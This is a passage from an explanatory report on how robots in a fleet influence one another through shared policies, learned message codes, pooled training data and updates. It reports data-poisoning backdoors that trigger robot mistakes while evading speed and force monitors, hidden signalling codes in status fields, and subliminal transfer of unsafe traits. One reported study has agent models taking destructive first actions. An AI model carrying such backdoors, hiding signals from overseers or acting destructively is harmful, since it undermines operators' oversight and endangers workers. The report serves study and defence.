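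In the harder simulated layout, raising the policy's rate from 10 to 120 decisions a second increased the number of parts collected from 8.9 to 11. On the real robots, performance dropped sharply at 120. The additional delay in real communication, position estimates and motor control is a likelier cause than the laser scanners. The scanners delivered only about 34 readings a second, so the policy often acted on an old reading, but the simulation included the same limit.

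### Robots that only watch one another

Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, a company video and post from May 2026, shows two humanoids tidying a bedroom in under two minutes and making the bed together. Figure says both robots run the same learned policy and coordinate using only images from their own cameras, with no messages, shared planner or central coordinator.

Figure describes each robot as inferring its partner's intent from motion, but the video can be explained without this, because a policy can learn to respond to a moving arm or a shifting comforter without representing intent. The robots can also affect each other through the comforter, since a pull on one side moves the fabric on the other.

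Figure does not report how many attempts the robots made or how many succeeded. It also does not compare the result with a run in which they could not see each other, which would show how much the partner's motion matters. The demonstration took place in a bedroom, so it is evidence of what two humanoids can do rather than of how robots work in factories.

*Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations* (Matsumoto, Kinjo and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of coordination on up to 40 real robots. The robots, each about 14 centimetres wide, pushed 28 boxes towards a hole in the middle of an arena. Each had a camera and no radio contact with the others. An operator demonstrated the task by driving one robot with a joystick, and the policy learned to copy the demonstrations.

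To find out what the other robots should do during demonstrations, the team recorded one set with them standing still and another with them moving under a policy it had already trained. The policy trained among stationary robots moved more boxes. In tests with ten robots, robots using that policy travelled 10.5 metres on average. Those using the policy trained among moving robots averaged 8.0 metres and often got stuck in traffic jams.

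Matsumoto and colleagues suspect that moving robots made the demonstrations less consistent. The demonstrations among parked robots contained no motion by other robots, so the policy trained on them could learn to avoid its neighbours but not to predict them. For this task, avoidance worked better than the team's attempts to teach anticipation. Watching robots work without colliding is therefore not enough to infer that they predict one another's movements.

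Avoidance became less effective as the arena filled up. With 20 robots, the best policy's throughput fell, although tripling the training data reduced the problem. Robots collided head-on, took boxes from one another and sometimes pushed another robot into the hole. With 40 robots, throughput rose only slightly.

Motion can also carry precise information. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of robots in which only one knows where an obstacle is. Each robot has a safety filter, software that changes a planned command as little as possible to keep the robot within a limit. If the second robot knows the first robot's planned command and the filter's rule, it can work out the obstacle's position from the filter's change to that command.

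An invented example on a straight line shows the calculation. The safety margin is the squared distance to the obstacle's centre minus the squared safety radius, which is 1 metre. The filter lets this margin shrink by at most half in one step. A robot at 0 metres plans to move to 3 metres, but the filter stops it at 2. The observer calls the obstacle's position θ and sets the new margin equal to half the old one:

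(θ − 2)² − 1 = ½(θ² − 1)

This simplifies to θ² − 8θ + 7 = 0, so θ = 1 or θ = 7. The filter held the robot back, so the obstacle must be ahead of it, at 7 metres. The margin has indeed fallen from 48 to 24.

In 100 simulated trials, robots using Nguyen and colleagues' method found 90% of the obstacles and averaged 0.1 collisions per trial. Robots using a rule that acted only at the edge of the danger area found 19% and averaged 5.6 collisions. The robot that knew about the obstacle usually reacted only after its partner had hit it.

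The team also tested the method on two four-legged robots joined by a rope. The front robot avoided obstacles that only the rear one knew about. But a motion-capture system tracked both robots, and each had direct access to the other's filtered command. The test therefore shows that the calculation is fast enough for real machines, but not that a factory robot could do the same with its own camera. The method also depends on correct assumptions about the partner. If a robot brakes because of a fault, its partner could wrongly infer an obstacle.

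### A rule of the road that nobody wrote

Two separately trained robots may also make wrong assumptions about which way the other will move. In a simple game that models the earlier case of two vehicles learning to pass on the same side, each vehicle keeps to its own right or left. Matching choices score 1, and a mismatch, which blocks the aisle, scores −1.

| | Robot B keeps right | Robot B keeps left |
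|---|---|---|
| **Robot A keeps right** | 1 | −1 |
| **Robot A keeps left** | −1 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that robot A keeps right, and q the probability that robot B does. Their average score is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). If both choose at random, p and q are 0.5 and the average score is 0.

Suppose chance events early in training push both probabilities to 0.55. The average score changes with p at a rate of 2(2q − 1), which is 0.2, so A gains by keeping right more often, as does B. If the training program changes each probability by a tenth of this rate, both rise to 0.57. The rate is then 0.28, and the next step takes them to about 0.6. The preference keeps strengthening until both robots always keep right. If they had started at 0.45, they would have ended up always keeping left.

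A second fleet trained in the same way may therefore settle on the opposite convention. Suppose an operator puts ten robots from each fleet in the same warehouse. If every pair met once, 100 of the 190 meetings would be between a robot that keeps right and one that keeps left. Those meetings would end in a blockage, and the average score would fall from 1 to about −0.05.

Researchers who study coordination with unfamiliar partners test for this problem with *cross-play*. They pair policies from separate training runs and compare the pair's score with the score each policy gets with a copy of itself. Testing only copies cannot reveal this mismatch, because both copies keep right with the same probability p, and their average score, (2p − 1)², is never negative.

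The robot experiments described above do not include such a test. Abdalwhab and colleagues ran the same policy on both robots, Figure's humanoids share a single policy, and Matsumoto and colleagues used copies of one policy in each trial.

The closest evidence comes from the box-pushing policy that was trained among moving robots running an earlier policy, then tested among copies of itself. This change of neighbours may have contributed to its traffic jams, but the team did not separate its effect from that of inconsistent demonstrations. The aisle game shows how a mismatch could arise between separately trained fleets, but these experiments do not show how often it would happen in a warehouse.

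The simplest remedy is for engineers to set the convention themselves, by requiring every robot to keep right or by having the fleet manager assign a side. They can also train each robot with some partners that keep right and others that keep left. With a partner equally likely to do either, any fixed choice scores 0 on average, so a robot can do better only by watching which way its partner starts to move and matching it. This works if one robot moves first, but if each waits for the other, neither gets through.

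## Messages whose meaning robots learn for themselves

Engineers can leave a message field empty and let training determine both what a robot puts in it and how other robots respond. The result is a *learned code*, a set of signals whose meanings no engineer chose. Two fleets trained in the same way can learn different codes, just as they can settle on opposite sides of an aisle.

### How an empty field acquires a meaning

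Suppose a scout robot can see which of two aisles is clear, and a carrier robot has to choose one. The scout can send 0 or 1, and the team earns a point if the carrier gets through. If, by chance, the scout sends 1 slightly more often when the left aisle is clear, and the carrier turns left slightly more often after receiving 1, training strengthens both habits until 1 means "left", though 0 would have worked just as well.

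Neither habit pays without the other, which makes codes hard to discover by trial and error. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this problem by using the receiver's errors to correct the sender. One training step of their method, differentiable inter-agent learning, works like this:

1. The sender's network takes in its own observation, its last action and any message from the previous step.
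2. The network estimates the value of each possible action. It also outputs a number, m, as its message.
3. The training program adds random noise to m and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.
4. At the next step, the receiver's network takes in this number and estimates the value of its own actions. The program usually picks the action with the highest estimate.
5. The team receives its shared reward. The program compares the receiver's estimate with that reward plus the value it expects from later steps. The difference is the error.
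6. The program works backwards through the receiver's network to find how a different message would have changed the error. It continues back into the sender's network and adjusts both.

For example, the receiver might estimate an action's value at 0.4 when it turns out to be 1, an error of 0.6. If a slightly higher number from the sender would have raised the estimate to 0.45, the program adjusts the sender to output a higher number in that situation.

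After training, nothing passes back from receiver to sender. The sender transmits 1 if m is positive and 0 otherwise. Foerster and colleagues found the noise in step 3 essential for good performance, probably because it pushes the sender to produce large positive or negative numbers, which keep their meaning after this rounding. They tested the method on communication riddles and image tasks, not on robots.

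Training still often fails to find a code. Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, simulated two arms holding a bar, with the target visible to only one of them. That arm could send one of four symbols, or 2 bits, per decision. Teams that learned a code from scratch scored 0.56 on average, where 1 is complete success. Teams without messages scored 0.49, and the difference was within chance variation. When training started with a receiver that already responded to a code written by engineers, the average rose to 0.86. Those teams also inherited trained movements and had twice as much training in total, which may explain part of the gain.

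Codes are also less likely to arise when robots can get the same information another way. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026) describes simulated e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. Their controllers evolved by selection, and they could send a one-bit signal. The signal disappeared when its information was available through another channel. Without such a channel, it appeared in most runs, but each main condition had only three runs.

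*Evaluating the Transfer of Co-Evolved Communication from 2D to 3D Simulation* (2026) notes that selection can stabilise signals that nobody rewarded directly. It adds that an evolved signal may not do what an observer would assume.

Separately trained teams usually cannot use one another's codes. In another of Chauhan and Bera's simulations, a flying observer told a ground vehicle which of four sectors contained its goal. Teams using their own code succeeded 98% of the time. When the researchers paired senders and receivers from different training runs, success fell to 14%. Relabelling the symbols barely helped, so the codes differed in more than which symbol stood for each sector.

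### Learned messages on physical robots

Most of this research uses simulation. *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (Koirala and Campbell, 2026) reports one of the few tests on physical robots. Each robot senses only its nearest neighbour and sends the others a short list of numbers. The policy learned by imitating an expert policy that knew the state of every robot, rather than from a shared reward. The expert's demonstrations contained no messages. Training shaped the messages to help the robots reproduce the expert's movements and predict what they would observe next.

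The policy can calculate a movement with or without the messages. Call the result without messages u₀ and the result with them u₁. A weight, w, sets how strongly the messages affect the final movement:

u = (1 − w)u₀ + wu₁

In simplified terms, suppose a robot would drive straight ahead without messages and turn 10 degrees left with them.

- With w = 0, the robot ignores the messages and drives straight ahead.
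- With w = 1, it makes the full adjustment and turns 10 degrees left.
- With w = 2, it doubles the adjustment and turns 20 degrees left.

Koirala and Campbell tried these settings, and w = 0.5, with two simulated robots. The paths looked more coordinated as w rose, but they report no collision rates for the different settings. A stronger response to messages also magnifies the effect of a wrong message, so it is not necessarily safer.

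In the physical test, four small wheeled robots called Thymios swapped diagonally opposite positions using the policy trained in simulation. A simple controller steered each robot towards a point on its predicted path, with no separate safety layer. The test did not vary w, and Koirala and Campbell report neither a success rate nor a physical run without messages.

In simulations with four robots, 97% reached their goals without a collision when they exchanged messages, compared with 31% under a version of the policy without messages. That gap probably overstates the value of communication, because a simpler imitation policy without messages had a 62% success rate. Adding learned messages to it raised the rate to 79%.

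In the examples shown, all the robots still reached their goals when communication was off 75% of the time, because each could continue with its earlier plan. When communication was off 95% of the time, only one robot reached its goal.

Other hardware evidence is more limited. *Heterogeneous Policy Networks for Composite Robot Team Communication and Coordination* (Seraj, Paleja and colleagues, 2026) reports a demonstration on physical robots of a method that learns messages made of ones and zeros. *Latent Telepathy* (Wang, Zheng and Wu, 2026) tested whether a small decoding program could detect a hazard from a numerical summary of a real robot's camera image. The program was right in all 102 decisions, but so was a simple rule that counted red pixels. The robot did not drive in response to the decisions.

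None of these tests took place in a factory. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (2026) describes a gap between theoretical communication models and practical use, which exists partly because some methods assume perfect links. Abdalwhab and colleagues ran learned policies on real machine-tending robots, but they still call deployment in industrial environments challenging.

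### Two tests for communication

Varied messages alone do not show that robots are communicating. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes *positive signalling*, where a message depends on what the sender observes or does, from *positive listening*, where the message changes what the receiver does.

*Mutual information* measures either relationship. It is the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. For a message M and an action A, it is

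I(M; A) = Σ p(m, a) log₂[p(m, a) ÷ (p(m)p(a))]

The sum covers every combination of message and action. p(m, a) is the probability that message m and action a occur together, and p(m) and p(a) are their separate probabilities. If the message and action are unrelated, p(m, a) equals p(m)p(a), every logarithm is zero, and the mutual information is 0 bits.

Suppose a robot receives one of two equally likely messages, 0 or 1. It yields with probability 0.9 after message 1 and 0.1 after message 0, so it yields half the time overall.

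| | Robot yields | Robot continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Message 1** | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| **Message 0** | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If the message and action were unrelated, each cell would contain 0.25. The mutual information is therefore

2 × 0.45 × log₂(0.45 ÷ 0.25) + 2 × 0.05 × log₂(0.05 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 0.763 − 0.232 ≈ 0.53 bits

A robot that always yielded to message 1 and never to message 0 would give 1 bit.

Recorded messages and actions alone cannot show that a robot is listening. If two robots see the same obstacle, one may send message 1 and the other may brake because of what its own camera shows. The log could still give 0.53 bits, even though the second robot ignored the message. To test for listening, engineers have to choose the message themselves, keep everything else the same and see whether the receiver's action changes.

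They also need to do the calculation separately for each situation. If message 1 makes a robot yield at one crossing and continue at another, the effects can cancel out in the average.

Lowe and colleagues showed that signalling can be misleading. They trained pairs of agents on simple games in which each agent sent a message and then chose an action. The rewards changed every round, so knowing the other agent's plan could have been useful. The agents' messages predicted their own actions, with mutual information of about 0.20 on the paper's scale in the smallest game.

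The team then replaced every message with a random one before the other agent received it. The original messages could no longer influence the receiver, but they still predicted their senders' actions almost as well as before, at 0.198. In the normal version, changing the message had almost no effect on the receiver in 89% of the smallest games.

The agents had passed the signalling test without communicating. Their messages reflected their actions because the same network layers produced both. Those layers learned to sort situations by the best action, so the messages followed the same pattern. When the team used separate networks for messages and actions, the measure fell to 0.028.

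Switching messages off is also an imperfect test of whether agents respond to them. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks can fail on unfamiliar inputs, including an empty message that never occurred in training. Retraining without the channel avoids that problem, but *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out that the channel's extra network capacity may help agents learn even if they never communicate through the channel.

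Replacing a message with a realistic one from a different situation is a more informative test. Wang and colleagues ran this test in a simulation where a stationary scout saw which of two corridors contained a hazard and sent a numerical summary of its camera image to another robot. With the correct message, the second robot always chose the clear corridor. With a real message from another simulation, it chose correctly 49% of the time, no better than chance.

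In a simpler grid version, corrupting the messages made 10 of the 12 successful policies fail. The other two had learned to look into a corridor and turn back if necessary, so they did not need the messages.

### A permitted field and a hidden code

An operator may authorise a field for learned messages without knowing what they will mean. Engineers can limit the field's size, record its contents and test its effect on other robots. A *hidden code* instead uses a channel intended for something else, such as the last digit of a battery reading, the timing of a status message or a slight swerve.

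A hidden code can arise without anyone intending to conceal it. If one policy can change the battery reading it transmits, and another policy takes that reading as input, training could give the last digit a second meaning. Ordinary code that copies the reading directly from the battery sensor would prevent this.

Recording a learned code is easier than interpreting it. In Chauhan and Bera's simulation of the observer and vehicle, the symbols mixed information about the goal's sector and the direction the vehicle had to steer. A decoder fitted to one training run identified the sector 54% of the time, compared with 45% for always guessing the most common one. On codes from other runs, it was right only 27% of the time, so engineers would need a new decoder after retraining. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) proposes a way to extract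 rules from such codes automatically, but notes that researchers have not yet studied how to interpret the codes extensively.

Engineers can still calculate how much a field could carry. A two-byte status field contains 16 bits, enough for 65,536 different values. If a robot sends it ten times a second, it can carry at most

16 × 10 = 160 bits per second

The amount of information that affects another robot may be far smaller. In the yielding example, a robot making ten separate decisions a second would receive only about 5.3 bits per second. Even a low-rate code can cause harm, because a single wrong bit could send a vehicle into an occupied aisle.

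The 160-bit limit assumes that the robot sends at fixed times. If it could choose among eight moments that the receiver can tell apart, each message would carry another 3 bits, which adds 30 bits per second at ten messages per second. How many moments the receiver can distinguish depends on clock precision and network delays. Fixed sending times remove this channel, but an urgent message may then have to wait up to a tenth of a second.

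Motion is even harder to limit. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so how much information they can carry depends on how finely other robots can measure them. Robots also have to move to do their work. In Chauhan and Bera's simulation of two arms, the angle of the shared bar would have revealed to one arm where the other was steering, so the researchers removed the bar's position and movement from that arm's observations. A factory robot may need that information to carry the bar safely.

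None of the studies described here documents a factory fleet developing an unauthorised signalling code. Their simulations and laboratory tests show how learned codes can arise, but not how often this happens in factories. Researchers also study hidden signalling among software agents that exchange text, which can carry a second meaning much more easily.

### What the controls cost

Engineers can avoid an unreadable code by giving every symbol a fixed meaning. In the two-arm simulation, Chauhan and Bera's fixed vocabulary scored 0.94, compared with 0.56 for the learned code with the same four symbols. A stronger learning method raised the learned code's score to 0.69. For the flying observer and ground vehicle, the fixed vocabulary and the learned code both scored at least 0.98.

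In these tasks, controlling the vocabulary did not reduce performance. But the engineers already knew that the receiver needed to be told which of four targets to aim for. A fixed vocabulary could perform worse when the useful information is harder to anticipate. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) also compares engineered with learned messages and describes learned protocols as often brittle and hard to debug. Chauhan and Bera point out that its engineered messages could carry more information than its learned ones, so the comparison was uneven.

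A narrower message field limits how much a code can carry, but several studies report little or no loss from narrowing it. In *Learning what to say and how precisely*, Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues (2025) cut the bandwidth of four learning methods more than tenfold while matching or improving performance. In *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) report that their method used 71.4% less bandwidth and still performed much better than no communication. Seraj and colleagues report a 200-fold reduction.

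A 71.4% cut would reduce the two-byte field to about 46 bits per second, and a 200-fold cut would reduce it to less than one. The field may not shrink as easily, because it is already small and these studies measured their savings against the larger messages of other learned methods. Reducing the data sent also does not make the remaining bits readable.

Removing messages altogether gives the strongest control over the message field, but how much it reduces performance varies widely. In *CoLA*, Kashyap, Zong and colleagues (2026) trained simulated arms to exchange lists of 64 numbers, then retrained them with every message set to zero. In the hardest task, one arm saw a coloured marker on a box and handed the box to a second arm, which had to place it on the matching tray. The other tasks were simple handovers.

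| Task | What the arms could see | Success with messages | Success without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching tray | Own wrist cameras; the second arm almost never saw the marker | 76.0% | 1.3% |
| Two-arm handover | Own wrist cameras | 74.8% | 64.3% |
| Two-arm handover | Wrist cameras and a shared overhead view | 90.6% | 88.3% |
| Three-arm handover | Wrist cameras and a shared overhead view | 63.5% | 60.0% |

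The differences with the overhead camera were within the normal variation between training runs. In the tray task, missing colour information alone can't explain the fall to 1.3%. If the second arm had still placed the box as reliably as before but guessed among the three trays, it would have succeeded at least 25% of the time. The messages probably also helped with the handover itself, or removing them disrupted training.

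Operators can sometimes avoid the drawbacks of learned messages by giving robots the information another way. In the two-arm handover, arms with an overhead camera and no messages succeeded 88.3% of the time, compared with 74.8% for arms with messages but no overhead camera.

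## Behaviour passed on through shared data, models and updates

One robot can influence another through shared training data even if engineers switch off every message between them, though more slowly. Robot A uploads a record of its work, a training program uses the record to change a shared policy, and robot B behaves differently after its next update. The two robots may be in different buildings and never sense each other.

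### From one robot's failure to another robot's movement

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a system that trained shared policies on up to 96 AgiBot G2s, which are two-armed robots. The five tasks took place on tabletops. In the longest, a robot spent two to three minutes packing a phone and its accessories into a box. The policy for each task was a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Engineers first trained it on human demonstrations and corrections. After that, it learned from the robots' own attempts:

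1. Robot A attempts the task, and a computer at the site records its camera images, joint positions and movements.
2. An operator marks the attempt as a success or a failure and resets the table. The site computer then sends the whole record, about 1.6 gigabytes for phone packaging, to a remote server.
3. A successful attempt joins a shared store. After a failure, the program takes up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the end and searches the store for similar moments in successful attempts, including those of other robots.
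4. The program makes training more likely to use the movements around the closest matches, usually ten of them. It never trains on the failed movements.
5. The updated policy goes into service, and robot B now moves differently in a situation that robot A got wrong.

The operator has authorised this channel, but nobody specified robot B's new movement.

The team tested each policy on two robots that had supplied no training data. These robots packed the phone correctly in 79.2% of trials before the training with 96 robots, and in 98.3% (118 of 120) after it. The improvement therefore carried over to other robots of the same model, but the team did not test it on other models or on a production line.

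Shared training can also make every robot perform worse. When only eight robots supplied data, the updated policies did worse than the starting ones at phone packaging and stool assembly. With 16 robots, phone packaging reached 86.7%, but it fell to 64.2% when the team turned off the search for similar moments and sampled all successes equally. A fleet given that policy would have performed worse than before the update, even though the policy was trained only on recordings of successes.

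*SOP* (2026) describes another fleet-learning system, in which robots usually receive a new policy within seconds or tens of seconds. They switch to it at a safe point, such as between two attempts, so that the policy does not change during a movement. The published algorithm sends each updated policy to all the robots without testing it first.

### Copied weights, pooled data and federated learning

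A network's *weights* are the internal numbers that training adjusts. Copying them to every robot gives each one the same policy, even if no robot supplied data. For example, Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a balance controller that the company trained in simulation on human motion data. The company says the controller works across its fleet.

Robots can pool data by sending their recordings to one place. Amazon trained its DeepFleet forecasting models on data pooled this way, and the 96-robot system combines pooled data with a shared policy. Engineers can inspect the recordings, but a large fleet produces far more than people can watch. In the phone-packaging run, for example, each robot finished a recording about every four minutes.

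In *federated learning*, the recordings stay with the robots. Each robot trains its own copy of the policy and sends only the changes in its weights to a server, which averages them and returns the result. If robot k trained on nₖ examples out of a total of n and found a change Δₖ, the shared change is

Δ = Σ (nₖ ÷ n) Δₖ

Sending the server weight changes instead of images keeps the factory's images private, but it also prevents the server's engineers from checking them. Suppose ten robots have equal amounts of data, and nine report a change of +0.01 in one weight while a faulty tenth reports −1. The average is (0.09 − 1) ÷ 10 = −0.091, so one robot has reversed the direction of the update for all ten. If the server limits each report to between −0.02 and +0.02, the average becomes +0.007. The limit reduces the damage from one extreme report but does little against a small error that most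 of the robots share.

### When ten robots share one fault

A *common-cause failure* is one fault that makes several robots fail together. Suppose each of ten robots has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fault per shift. If the faults are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same shift is

(1 ÷ 1,000)¹⁰ = 10⁻³⁰

Now suppose that 1% of each robot's fault probability comes from a cause common to all ten, such as a bad update. The chance that they all fail together is then about

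0.01 × (1 ÷ 1,000) = 10⁻⁵

That is 10²⁵ times as likely. With three shifts a day, it would happen about once in 91 years at one site, or roughly once a year across 100 such sites. If the common share were 50%, the average wait at one site would be less than two years.

Every case averages one robot fault per 100 shifts. With a 1% common share, the chance that at least one robot fails in a shift also stays at about 1%. An operator who counts only individual faults could therefore miss the shared cause until it makes robots fail together.

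Robots running the same policy can fail at different times because each sees a different scene. They are most likely to fail together when the scene changes for all of them, for instance when a supplier changes the colour of a box. Keeping half the fleet on an older version reduces this risk, but successive versions share most of their training and may share the fault too.

Engineers contained individual faults in the 96-robot system, but the robots still depended on shared equipment. During a run of almost eight hours, faults occurred about every 22 minutes and affected 22 robots. The software restarted the affected robot's control program while the others continued, so the fleet lost only 1.3% of total robot time to faults. It also discarded any movement calculated before the restart, since the robot might no longer be in the same position. Six remote servers handled the policy's calculations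 and training for the whole fleet over a single network link. If that link failed, every robot could stop, and restarting them individually would not help.

### Hidden triggers in robot policies

An attacker can also plant a shared fault deliberately through *data poisoning*, which means slipping altered examples into the training data. This may create a *backdoor*, a hidden response that appears only when the robot encounters a particular trigger, such as an object on the table.

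In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) altered five training demonstrations, a tenth of the set, to link an ordinary workplace object with a mistake such as dropping a screw. They tested two commercial arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6, on two tasks each, with ten runs per task with the object in view and ten without. For each task, the arms completed 8 to 10 of the ten runs without the object and made the planned mistake in 8 to 10 of the ten runs with it.

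The study is preliminary. With only ten runs, a result of 9 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%. Zhang and colleagues also give no results for a policy trained only on unaltered demonstrations, so their figures cannot confirm the claim that poisoning left normal performance intact.

Dropping a screw need not exceed any limit on speed, force or position, so a monitor that checks only those limits may miss it. Zhang and colleagues tried two other defences on the sorting task:

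- Further training on clean demonstrations barely helped. The trigger still worked in three or four of five runs, and the arm completed the task in none.
- Software that removed suspicious background objects from the camera image cut the trigger's success to one run in five. The paper also counts all five runs as completed, without explaining the overlap.

The image-cleaning software relies on the trigger being away from the objects the robot is handling. On a small computer suited to factory use, the software reduced output from 32 task cycles in ten minutes to 29.

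A backdoor can also direct a whole sequence of movements. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, altered 1% of the training demonstrations for four vision-language-action models. In simulation, the trigger made robots complete the attacker's chosen task in an average of 78.2% of trials. Without the trigger, the models' average success at their normal tasks was about 3 to 4 percentage points below published results for unaltered versions, although the test conditions may have differed. A drop that small would be easy to miss in ordinary performance tests. The team also used the backdoor to redirect a real robot.

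Huang and colleagues assumed that the attacker controlled both the training and the altered demonstrations. Their result therefore applies more to the risk of buying a finished model from an untrusted supplier than to the risk of a few bad recordings in a company's own data. *TMT* (2026) shows simulated examples of attacks with different effects, in which the robot moves away from its task, carries off the wrong object or opens its gripper too early.

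These experiments did not train a policy on data from a working fleet. The 96-robot system would have some protection, because it learns only from attempts an operator has marked as successful. A recording of a dropped part should fail the operator's check, but the check would not help if someone falsified the label or if the harmful movement did not affect the outcome.

Once a fleet is running a policy with a backdoor, any robot that sees the trigger may respond to it. If the trigger is an object, another robot could activate the backdoor by carrying that object into view.

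### Traits carried by unrelated data

Checking recordings for bad behaviour works only if the behaviour is visible in them, and research on language models shows that it may not be. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed one model, the teacher, to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything not in the required number format, then trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

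Cloud and colleagues call this *subliminal learning*. Harmful traits also passed to students. One teacher, which had been trained to write insecure code, gave harmful answers on other subjects. A student trained only on numbers it generated gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the comparison models.

A tiny model with two weights shows how this can happen. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both teacher and student start with weights of (0, 0). Training on some trait moves the teacher to (0.3, 0.1). The student then learns to imitate the teacher on an unrelated input, (1, 1):

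1. The teacher's output is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and the student's is 0, so the error is 0.4.
2. The training program changes each student weight by half the error times the input, which moves the student to (0.2, 0.2).
3. The input that tests for the trait is (1, 0). The teacher's output is 0.3, and the student's has risen from 0 to 0.2, although the student never trained on that input.

The student learned part of the trait because both inputs use the same weight, w₁. If its weights had started at (0.5, −0.1), its output for (1, 1) would already have matched the teacher's output of 0.4, and training would not have changed them.

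Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher takes one small training step. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher, its weights cannot move in the opposite direction to the teacher's, whatever data it uses. In their experiments, traits passed reliably only between models with the same or closely matched starting points. They also found the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, but their main results concern language models.

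Researchers disagree about how closely related models must be for behaviour to pass between them. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that differed in starting weights, size or design, so using models from different suppliers may reduce the risk without removing it. The paper also finds that the effect does not depend on low-rank training, which adjusts a model through a small set of added weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) had found the effect only with that method.

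Some later experiments come closer to robotics:

- *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the effect in models that process both images and text. Many robot policies build on models of this type.
- Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, transferred part of a backdoor. Their teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number sequences did so for 23.5% of such prompts, and never for prompts with men's names.
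- *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a trait can pass through the scores a language model gives to another model's answers. This could matter if a fleet operator replaced human success labels with a model's judgements.

The closest experiment used software agents that carry out computer tasks. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher model to prefer deleting things, then had it produce plans for safe tasks. They discarded every plan that mentioned deletion and trained student models on the rest. In ambiguous situations, the students' first action was destructive 35.5% of the time on average, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The rates for three separately trained students ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%.

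No one appears to have published a replication on robots, but fleet learning meets one of the conditions, because each version of a policy learns from the movements of earlier versions. To test for the effect directly, engineers could give one robot policy an unwanted habit, such as releasing objects too early, and record it only on tasks where the habit cannot appear. They would then train a second policy on those recordings and check whether it had picked up the habit.

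### Checking an update before it reaches the whole fleet

A *digital signature* lets a robot check where an update came from. The developer's release system calculates a short fingerprint of the model file and signs it with a secret key. The robot recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature with a matching public key. If anyone has changed the file, the check fails and the robot should refuse the update. This blocks forged updates, including any that an infected robot tries to pass on. It does not detect a backdoor in a model that the developer signed in good faith.

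To trace such a fault, engineers need *data provenance*, a record of where each model and its training data came from. Cloud and colleagues argue that safety evaluations may have to examine these origins as well as behaviour. The 96-robot system already attaches the robot's station, the attempt and the policy version to the movements it sends back. A full record would also include who labelled each attempt, which model the engineers started from and which recordings went into each version. The law may also require some of these records, and may limit how far a machine can change after it is sold.

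In a *staged release*, the operator first installs an update on a few robots. Suppose five robots run it for 200 hours each without a fault, a total of 1,000 robot-hours. If faults occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none is e^(−1,000λ). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

e^(−1,000λ) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.003 faults per robot-hour

Across 500 robots, this still allows 500 × 0.003 = 1.5 faults per hour. The true rate may be far lower, but the trial cannot show that it is.

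The operator would need about 36,000 fault-free robot-hours to bring the bound down to one fault a day across the fleet. Five robots running continuously would take 300 days, and 50 would take 30 days. Enlarging the trial in steps is therefore quicker, but each step exposes more robots to a possible fault.

The calculation also assumes that the trial robots encounter the same conditions as the rest of the fleet. Five robots tested in one aisle may never encounter a problem that occurs only in another. A backdoor could go undetected for any number of trial hours if its trigger never appeared.

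Delaying updates can also slow learning. In the phone-packaging tests with 16 robots, the policy reached 86.7% when the robots received a new version every 500 training steps, but 80% when they received one every 1,500. Updating every 100 steps was worse, at 75%. An operator could let a small group of robots update often to collect data, while the rest of the fleet runs only versions that have passed a staged release.

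If a fault appears after release, the operator can *roll back* the fleet to an earlier version. Each robot should keep a signed copy of that version so that it can switch without a network connection. Before switching, it should finish or safely stop its current movement. The signature check must allow approved rollbacks without letting an attacker reinstall a version with a known weakness.

Rolling back the weights leaves the training data unchanged. Suppose version 12 introduces a bad habit, and recordings from robots running it help train versions 13 and 14. Returning to version 11 removes the habit from the robots, but the recordings from versions 12 to 14 remain in the shared store. Unless engineers use the provenance records to find and exclude them, the next round of training could bring the habit back.

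## Language-model planners that pass claims from robot to robot

A robot's planner can be a *language model*, a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text. A sentence from another robot can then change the robot's behaviour at its next step, whereas shared training data changes it at the next update. Robots with such planners can report on their work in ordinary words. Engineers can read these messages, unlike many learned codes, but the messages can still be false.

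### From a sentence to a movement

In the simplest arrangement, one model plans for the whole team. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Coordination for Multi-Robot Teams with Large Language Models*, describe a system called LAN2CB that works this way:

1. A person describes the mission in ordinary language.
2. The model breaks the mission into tasks and works out which depend on others. It arranges them in a *behaviour tree*, a diagram whose branches run tasks one after another or at the same time.
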